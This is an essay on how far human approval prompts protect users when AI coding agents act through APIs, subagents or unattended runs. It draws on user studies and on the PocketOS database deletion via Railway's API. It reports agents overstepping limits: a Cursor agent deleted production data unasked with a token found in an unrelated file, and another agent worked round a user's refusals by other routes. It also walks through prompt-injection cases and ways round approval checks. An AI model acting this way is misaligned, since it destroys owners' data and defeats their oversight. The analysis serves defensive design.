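# Whether approval safeguards hold when AI agents act through APIs and other agents

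## Approval prompts and the assumptions behind them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out, for example by reading a file or running a command. Many agents use their user's own access to files and accounts, so developers commonly require a person's approval for riskier actions. The program pauses and displays an approval prompt, which briefly describes the action and lets the person allow or refuse it. Approval prompts are an interface-level safeguard, meaning a limit that works by showing something to a person. A much older example is the confirmation box that appears before a computer empties its recycle bin.

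Approval prompts are standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building such systems, recommends explicit human confirmation before an agent deletes files, sends emails or makes purchases. Its rule for when an agent should stop and turn to a person is

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

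The agent stops if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The list triggers a prompt only if someone has included the action and the software recognises that a given request matches it.

Agents increasingly act where there is no screen to show an approval prompt. They send requests directly to other companies' services, run overnight, and start other agents to do parts of a job. Whether the limit still holds there depends on what role the prompt played in enforcing it.

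### One file deletion, step by step

Suppose a user tells a coding agent on a laptop to remove an old draft of a report. The agent's software sends the request to the model with a list of tools, which are operations the software offers to the model. Each tool has a name, a description and an input format. One tool might delete a file, given its location.

The model cannot delete anything itself. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The software around the model, called the harness, then carries out the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop. The harness queries the model, runs any tool call it returns, adds the output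 to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. One user message can set off hundreds of tool calls.

The harness can show an approval prompt between receiving a tool call and running it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical prompt shows a one-line description and the exact command, and lets the user answer yes, yes without asking again for commands of the same form, or no. Some prompts also offer a switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's permissions manual, the harness enforces the permission rules, not the model. Written instructions to the model change what it attempts but not what the harness allows.

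Whether the user sees a prompt for this deletion depends on the product. Deep Agents Code, a coding agent from the software company LangChain, asks by default before it deletes a file. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in its usual preset edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but requests approval for edits outside that folder or for network access. By that description, Codex would normally delete the old draft without asking. OpenAI recommends the preset for folders under version control, where a user can usually recover earlier versions, and read-only access elsewhere. That is a defensible choice, though version control can't recover a file that nobody saved to it.

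If the user presses yes, the harness passes the deletion to the operating system, which makes its own check. On Linux, the deletion call returns an error if the process (the running program) lacks write access to the directory that holds the file, according to the manual page published by Arch Linux. The check uses the process's user ID, so a harness running under the user's account passes wherever the user would, whether or not anybody pressed yes.

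If the draft is in an online storage service, deleting it means sending a request to the service's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. The service needs proof that the caller may use the account, often a bearer token, which is a digital credential that works for whoever holds it. A token has a scope, the set of actions and resources that it permits. Scopes tend to be coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that permission to send email, for example, does not specify the recipient or the task, and that a service receiving a plain API key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. The exchange does not involve a screen unless the caller's own software adds one.

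### Authentication, authorization and approval

People often confuse authentication, authorization and approval for such a request. Authentication establishes who is calling, authorization determines whether that caller may perform the action, and approval means a person has agreed to it.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding text of computer security, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which it can therefore hold accountable. In 1975 this was usually a person with an account. For AI agents, Surapani and colleagues list five layers of principal: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, an orchestrator (an agent that splits up a task),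 the subagents it starts to do the parts, and the tools or services at the end of the chain.

Authentication, authorization and approval can each be present without the others. A storage service may recognise an agent's token but refuse a deletion because the token's scope covers only reading. A user may approve a deletion that their employer's policy forbids, but that approval does not authorize it. The most important case for agents is a deletion request that no person has seen, sent with a token whose scope includes deletion. The request is authenticated and authorized, so the service has no reason to refuse it, and the harness was responsible for getting approval.

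Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has a term for something close to an approval prompt. A "prescript" is a rule to follow before access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Its stated purpose is to discourage abuse, which is a weaker aim than preventing it. Discouragement is about as much as a prompt can achieve when the agent already holds the access.

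### Four assumptions

An approval prompt protects somebody only if four things are true:

1. Every route to the action passes through the prompt.
2. A competent person answers it.
3. The request carries the authority of the party it appears to come from.
4. What runs is what the person approved.

An agent can bypass an approval prompt without trying to evade it. Claude Code lets users forbid the agent to read or edit a given file, but Anthropic notes that these rules cover the harness's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, not a Python script that opens files itself. A user who approves a clean-up script sees the script's name but is not asked about the deletions inside it, because the harness checks the command and not the files it affects. Delegation can create a similar gap. LangChain warns that when its automatic review stands in for the user, the review of a parent agent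 does not cover what its subagents do. The simplest way around a prompt is a direct API request with a working token, which is how an agent deleted a customer's data at the hosting company Railway.

The assumption that a competent person will answer the prompt fails most simply when no one is there. In a headless run, an agent session with no interactive screen where a person could respond, the software must refuse the action or allow it under a rule fixed in advance. Developers have also begun to let software decide on approvals while the user is still present. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex feature in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would take the first agent outside its permitted area. Such a reviewer could be better than a bored user, but it is a different safeguard, so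 evidence about human judgment does not carry over to it.

It is harder to tell from the screen on whose authority the agent is acting. A user might ask the agent to tidy a downloaded folder in which a notes file tells whoever reads it to remove the backups. Text in material an agent reads is called a prompt injection when the model takes it as an instruction. The resulting tool call appears in the user's session and runs under the user's account, although it carries out the wishes of whoever wrote the file. The harness has become what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone not entitled to it. Claude Code's sample prompt shows the command and a description of it, but not the text that led the model to propose it. A user might still refuse a command because it looks odd, but would have no such warning if it looked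 ordinary.

The last assumption can fail even with an attentive user and an honest request. The command in that sample prompt, `npm test`, runs whatever test script the project currently defines, so the user is approving only a name. If somebody edits the script afterwards, the same name runs a different program, and a saved "don't ask again" answer still matches it. File paths have the same weakness, since a path can come to point somewhere else between the prompt and the action. Some products close particular gaps. When one of Claude Code's tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved. LangChain ties each automatic decision to the exact calls under review and leaves the decision to a person if the user changes mode in the meantime.

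### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection mechanisms bear directly on these failures. Complete mediation means that a system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires.

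Saltzer and Schroeder draw two consequences from complete mediation that apply closely to agents. The first is that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which prompt injection prevents. The second is that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. A "Don't ask again" option remembers a result in this way. Claude Code saves such an answer for a shell command permanently within the same code repository, while an approval to modify files lapses when the session ends. It offers the lasting option only when the prompt can display everything the option would allow. This addresses the risk that users approve more than they were shown, but not the risk that circumstances later change.

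Approval prompts have never met the standard of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, including reads. Claude Code and Deep Agents Code both run a range of read-only operations without requiring approval, because a prompt for every file listing would make them unusable. But an agent that reads a file of passwords can cause harm without changing the file.

Least privilege limits the damage when an approval check fails. An agent that summarises documents does not need to delete them, and if its credential permits only reading, a mistakenly approved deletion will fail. The rule is difficult to apply to a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows at the start of a task which tools the task will need. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles, including least privilege, as warnings about where to look for trouble, not as absolute rules.

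### Below the interface

An enforcement point is a place in a system where software checks a request against a rule and can stop it. "Below the interface" means the enforcement points that work whether or not anybody is looking at a screen. From top to bottom, a request to delete the draft can meet these layers:

| Layer | What it has to go on | How it could stop the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | A person's answer to the description on display | The user presses no |
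| Harness | The tool call's name and inputs | A rule forbids deletions in this folder |
| Operating system | The account and restrictions under which the process runs | The process has no write access to the folder |
| Credential | The scope and lifetime of the token | The token permits reading only |
| Receiving service | The request, the token and the service's own records | The service refuses to delete files that it must retain |

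The credential sets a limit that the receiving service has to enforce. If the token grants broad permissions and the service accepts requests without checking them further, no safeguard remains at the lowest layer.

Users can turn off approval prompts and keep the other restrictions on an agent. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that rules forbidding an action hold in every mode of Claude Code, including the mode that skips prompts. OpenAI similarly separates the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Setting the policy to "never" removes the prompts, but the agent still cannot write outside the area the sandbox allows.

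Each layer misses some actions. Rules in the harness match the text of commands, and Anthropic cautions that a rule blocking a command is not a security boundary around the program, since the same program can be started by a differently written command. An operating-system sandbox catches those variants because it restricts the process and anything the process starts, but it has little control over tools that run elsewhere. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the harness's own shell tool, so tools supplied through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents, must enforce their own limits. For some tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and code execution, the action has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives a record of it.

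The lower layers also lack the information the prompt exists to obtain, which is whether the user wants this draft gone. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system built around agents that tries to keep the user's decision while moving the prompt to a lower layer. The system itself would interrupt a high-risk action to ask for human confirmation, then record who confirmed it, how far the confirmation extends and which version of the policy applied. An agent with no screen would then have to wait for an answer too. The design still relies on complete mediation, because a high-risk action that reached the outside world by a path outside the system's control would never trigger the prompt.

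## How well people judge what agents ask to do

Even attentive people approve many agent requests that they should refuse. In two experiments from 2026, people refused between a third and three quarters of the actions that the researchers counted as unsafe or unrequested. Users stand to lose this partial protection when agents act without prompting them.

### Unrequested actions in a simulated day

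Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the person had set and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. No real accounts were involved.

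One group (34 people) allowed or denied every action. In a second group (44 people), a language model reviewed each action first, letting eight through and passing ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group (35 people) wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The table shows the share of prompts that people approved for each overreach action.

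| Overreach action | Person decided every action | Model reviewed first | Person wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
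| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of these approvals are hardly mistakes. Yan counted actions beyond the assigned task as overreach, and many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight. Excluding that action, the overall rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. But people also approved actions they had ruled out minutes earlier, when they were asked before the simulation how they would want an assistant to handle various situations. In the group with rules, 56 prompts concerned an overreach action to which the person had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them.

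The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 of them, which left the decision to a later prompt. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, though participants could not have known that in advance. Choosing "never" for private data would have had no downside for them, but only 10 of 35 did. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

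It is unclear why this group approved so much, though selection probably explains part of the gap. The people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and would then see no prompt for it. Selection can't explain all of the gap, because the group also blocked less overreach in total (40%, against 60% for people who decided every action). Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, but the original randomised sample showed a similar gap. The difference from the group with model review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

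The group with model review saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten concerned overreach. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, so a shorter, better-targeted list of prompts did not produce better answers. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the whole session took about 11 minutes. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

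Yan's participants could at least see the overreach in the description of the action, but sometimes the request itself shows nothing wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile a batch of supplier invoices, then send an outside auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

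Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Detecting one requires a record of where each file came from. Their monitoring software keeps such a record by a simple rule: if the agent writes a file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, then the new file's recorded ancestry $\mathcal{L}(z')$ must include the ancestry of every input,

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

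The rule cautiously treats `report.csv` as derived from the raw rows even if the agent copied only a total. The user would then see a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether this helps by dividing 80 unpaid volunteers equally among four versions of the approval prompt. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six malicious ones, for 960 decisions in total.

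| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

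With a conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Approvals of legitimate requests fell only slightly, so people were not just refusing everything. The benefit of organising the same facts around the consequence is less certain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When violations depended on links across several steps, people did equally badly with both versions, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

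People probably judge requests less accurately in practice than they did in this test, where half of the requests were malicious. Someone who sees one attack in a thousand prompts has much less reason to stay alert. The better prompts also take about twice as long to answer. Fifty prompts in a working session, at 33 seconds each, would take 27 minutes.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems and found that the typical approval prompt is a raw command on a single line. The command may not show what will happen to the user's files, for example when it runs a clean-up script whose name doesn't reveal its deletions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file damage and found that this mismatch between what a command shows and what it does played a part in 31 of them.

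### Approval habits in daily work

Neither experiment lasted much longer than 20 minutes, whereas developers answer prompts for months. Surveys give some idea of what they do, though respondents may leave out behavior they don't want to admit.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often do so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet, external APIs or connected tools.

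Developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes were only slightly less likely to say they often approve some type of action without close review (61%, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could easily be chance). A developer reviewing code can inspect a finished text, but one approving an action has to predict its effects, which may leave no trace in the code. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review.

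Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association held after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also more lax than others on six of the seven types. One possible reason is that experienced users watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each prompt, but the survey can't confirm this.

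Approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be sensible, so 64% is not an error rate. Wu and colleagues also did not ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding many completed suspiciously fast.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, where people could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. People pay more attention when the stakes seem higher, with 77% saying they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain elevated privileges.

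Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, which a request to read a file can expose. A person who is less cautious about read requests has to notice from the file's name that it contains sensitive data.

Even a refusal may achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits the refusals were supposed to set. Pressing "no" blocks one action, but the agent still has the goal that led to it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single step.

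### Habituation

People pay less attention to a signal that keeps appearing and rarely matters. This is habituation, and for approval prompts it is often called approval fatigue. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

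Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which Salerno and colleagues cite as a sign of fatigue. This alone is weak evidence, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and an attentive person would accept most of it too. Following the same people over time would be a better test.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied a related task, the review of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Using 11,429 reviews over seven months, they compared the earlier and later decisions of 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects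 declined over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work with fewer comments would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewing a pull request is also slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt in the middle of a task, so I expect habituation to be worse for prompts, but none of these studies measured this.

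If attention does run down, every unnecessary prompt leaves the reviewer with less of it for later ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, therefore treats deciding when to ask as allocating a scarce resource. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. The paper's results come from a model, and Turan presents them as a reason to run a study with people.

### Permissions that only widen

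Tired users can usually press "always allow". Wang and colleagues found that the most common form of approval in production systems is a yes-or-no choice with an option to remember the answer. Each remembered approval adds to the actions that run without a prompt, and in ordinary use none are removed. Users can sometimes narrow permissions in the settings, but Wang and colleagues report that they rarely do. None of the 21 systems showed users how far permissions had grown during a session.

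A click meant to dismiss an interruption therefore becomes a standing permission. This is a problem for proposals to learn users' preferences from past approvals, which Wang and colleagues list as a research direction. They cite a system that predicts users' decisions with 85% accuracy. But Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and a system trained on such approvals would learn to repeat them.

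Narrower permissions would limit the damage. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that records where data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the action does to it. Permission to always read files in a project folder therefore doesn't let an agent upload them. The user can still extend a permission from one file to the whole folder by picking from a small set of options the system offers.

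### Whether human approval is indispensable

Despite all this, Wang and colleagues argue that agent security cannot do without human participation. The central problem, as they see it, is to judge whether an action matches what the user wants. They give five reasons why a model can't do this alone:

1. A model has to check actions against the user's instructions, which are often vague ("fix this bug").
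2. Some of the information it needs, such as what the user considers private, appears nowhere in those instructions.
3. Injected text that misleads the agent may also mislead a second model that reviews it.
4. People who state their wishes directly, for instance in a rule that limits reading to one folder, leave less to guesswork than a model that infers them.
5. Industry has settled on human control. Of the 21 systems, 16 let people set the agent's scope, 15 ask for approval at runtime and 14 let people write policies. None used the user's original request as an automatic standard for checking later actions.

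The point about missing information is the strongest, and the experiments by Hossain and colleagues support it. In tests with scripted attacks, their monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When they removed the comparison with the user's own restrictions, it caught 30 and raised 15 false alarms. The monitor could not have worked out on its own that this auditor should get only totals, but the user supplied that fact once, at the start. The result shows that somebody has to say what is off limits, which is different from approving each action.

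Wang and colleagues' fourth reason conflates rules with approval prompts. Software can check a precise rule about a folder every time, whereas a person clicking on a prompt makes a quick judgement from partial evidence. Yan's participants clicked "allow" on things they had just said they would never want. Rules have a human problem too, because those participants mostly declined to commit to any.

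Both reviewing models and people can be fooled. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work from Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Refusing every action the model flagged in Yan's experiment would have blocked all seven overreach actions, along with three of the eleven necessary ones. The model did better on overreach than any of the human groups, but this was a single model judging 18 scripted actions with no attacker present, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle prompt injection.

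The count of production systems is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues suggest, because it shows what companies ship, and an approval prompt is easy to build whether or not it works. The count is also from April 2026, and Claude Code and Codex now both offer modes in which a model makes approval decisions for the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes a similar convergence on human oversight, but adds that the industry's own evidence already shows per-action oversight under strain.

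Wang and colleagues concede much of this. They write that constant prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and that no existing mechanism combines a low burden with a strong guarantee. They still credit runtime approval with strong security guarantees because every sensitive action waits for explicit consent. I think this argument fails, since waiting for consent guarantees only that somebody answered, and the experiments show how often the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues had not run user studies of their own.

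Wang and colleagues propose improving human participation, much as browser makers redesigned security warnings that people used to ignore. Hossain and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that a better prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Wang and colleagues also favour asking only about risky actions, and cite a research prototype that stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. In Yan's study, the participants with model review worked under conditions close to this. They saw fewer prompts, most of them about actions that should have been refused, and approved nearly half of those actions.

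## The same action through a screen and through an API

An approval prompt can't stop a request that never reaches it, however well people judge the requests they do see. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent used a single request to the API of Railway, which hosted the data. Anyone who deleted the same data on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

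### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane recounts that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The volume turned out to hold production data, the records that PocketOS's customers were using, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

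Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts. The token was long-lived and had account scope, the broadest Railway offers, so it gave access to everything the account could reach. Railway's API handled the request like one from any script and ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

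Railway recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane had thought the recent backups were gone, because Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. PocketOS could not have known this at the time. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible.

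Railway had introduced the 48-hour undo eight months earlier for people who moved too fast or selected the wrong environment (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). It covered deletions made in the dashboard, but the API operation that the agent used still deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that the undo now covered volume deletions through the API. Railway also began to delay the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer how much access each kind of token gives.

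According to Railway's developer documentation, *Public API*, the dashboard runs on the same API that outside programs use. The agent used this public API, not a hidden back door. Railway had applied the delay to only one way of deleting a volume.

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports whether Cursor displayed an approval prompt before it ran the command. If it did, the prompt would have shown the name of the operation and a string of letters and digits identifying the volume. Nothing in the command indicated that the volume held production data.

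### What the agent, the customer and the provider got wrong

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it used a credential Crane had created for another purpose. When Crane asked why, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model's later explanation is newly generated text, not a record of what produced the action.

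The same answer listed the safety rules the agent had broken. The one it quoted in full forbade destructive git commands (git is a version control program) unless the user asked for them. A deletion through a hosting company's API is not a git command, so the rule didn't strictly cover it. Better wording might have helped, but Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. Tom's Hardware was not aware of any public statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

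PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs (2026) also faults the company for using the agent on live infrastructure rather than only in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging, but that separation gave little protection because a token on the same machine could reach production.

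Crane says in his defence that PocketOS did not know the token could delete volumes, because Railway gave no warning when he created it. Abdelwahab largely concedes this. Narrower tokens existed, but the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single environment within a project, so Crane is wrong that its tokens could not be limited by environment or resource. His claim that they could not be limited by operation is closer to the truth. In mariocodesforfun's Railway forum thread, *API token read only access*, a user who wanted a read-only token learned that tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them. The suggested workaround was to invite a second user with a lesser role.

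Even a token limited to one environment might not have saved PocketOS. A company's public web domains usually belong to its production environment, so a token for managing them would probably have reached the production volume too. The job called for a token that could only change domains. Railway now advises agents to use the narrowest token that does the job. It also offers viewer, member and admin levels to applications that connect through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. These levels are closer to what the job called for, but a program that manages domains would still need more than viewer access.

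Railway's most serious fault was not applying the 48-hour undo window it had already built to this action. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach or using a more cautious agent would also have prevented the loss, but both depend on somebody getting things right beforehand. An undo window works even when the agent and the customer have both made mistakes.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Large companies have had similar trouble, although the facts of the best-known case are disputed. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage of one service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, in December 2025. Kiro had reportedly chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Hart (2026) explains in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people's approval before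 it pushes changes. But it was running with its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It describes the event as extremely limited. Only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, went down, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

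Amazon added, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13 hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, that Kiro requests authorization before any action by default. That leaves open whether it did so in December. Kiro may have asked and the engineer may have misjudged the request and approved it, or the permissions may have let Kiro proceed without the usual sign-off. The case is therefore weaker evidence than PocketOS that an agent can bypass an approval.

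Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The engineer's role gave Kiro permission to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but an engineer might not have chosen to. In response, AWS now requires peer review before anyone gets access to production systems, which would limit both agents and engineers.

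### Why APIs run without a question

APIs carry out requests without a confirmation prompt because most of their callers are programs that cannot respond to one. Railway recommends its API for CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) pipelines, the automated jobs that test and publish software. When a developer submits a change, such a job might create a temporary copy of the application with its own database, run the tests and then delete the copy. It may do this dozens of times a day, including at night. If each deletion required confirmation, the job would wait until it timed out, and the unused copies would pile up.

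Abdelwahab describes the arrangement as a contract that pipelines have relied on, in which the caller authenticates and requests an operation, and it runs. Customers on Railway's Pro plan can make 10,000 requests an hour. Crane complained that the deletion faced no rate limit or cooling-off period, but an ordinary rate limit would not have helped, because the agent needed only one request.

This design was reasonable when people wrote the scripts. When a pipeline deletes a database every night, somebody wrote that line beforehand, and often a colleague reviewed it. An agent composes its request during the run, so if the API executes it without requiring confirmation, nobody has a chance to review it first. Abdelwahab also points out that, unlike a person who types a command and knows why, an agent works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift.

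The service can't easily treat an agent and a pipeline differently, because both can send the same operation with the same kind of token.

### Delaying, staging and reversing an action

The first reform Crane demands is a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples include typing the volume's name and approving the action by text message or email.

An API has no place to type a confirmation. A service could require the volume's name as an extra input, but a program that can send the deletion request can also send the name, so Crane's first example fails his own test. A text message to the owner's phone would pass, but it would also stop every pipeline that deletes things overnight unless the owner exempted those pipelines. An agent that found a token for an exempted pipeline could then delete things as freely as before.

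But a service can protect data without a confirmation prompt. It can accept a request immediately and delay the effect, as Railway now does with volume deletions. The pipeline can then continue, and the owner can still restore the data. A service can also stage changes, applying them only when somebody commits them. Railway's dashboard does this for changes such as adding a service or removing a database, and shows the differences before they are committed.

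How much protection a Railway user has still depends on the route:

| Route to Railway | Safeguard before the effect becomes final |
|---|---|
| Dashboard | Confirmation for deleting a project; 48 hours to undo project and volume deletions; staging for other changes |
| Public API | 48 hours to undo volume deletions |
| Railway's own agent | Staging of destructive operations for the user to review |
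| Hosted MCP server | A label on destructive tools, which the user's software may turn into a prompt |
| MCP server run locally | The same kind of label, then a preview, then a required input of `confirm: true` |

The local server's last step is an ordinary tool input that the model can fill in, even though it looks like a confirmation. The preview does not establish that a person agreed, but it gives the model better information and gives the harness a second chance to ask the user.

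Staging has the same weakness if the agent can also commit the changes. Railway's hosted server includes a tool, `accept-deploy`, that commits and deploys staged changes. Railway lists the tool as destructive in its documentation and expects the user's software to ask for confirmation, so the protection again depends on that prompt.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the time runs out. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. The owner of an agent that runs unattended over a holiday could easily miss that window. Even if the data is safe, an application may also stop working as soon as its database is gone.

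Delay works unusually well for deletion because the service can keep the data after the user believes it is gone. Payments can also be delayed, with some drawbacks, but once an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger, the service can't take it back. Some customers also need immediate deletion, for example to remove personal data they should not have. A service that offers them a faster route has to protect it separately, or it recreates the gap that Railway closed.

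### Human confirmation in the Model Context Protocol

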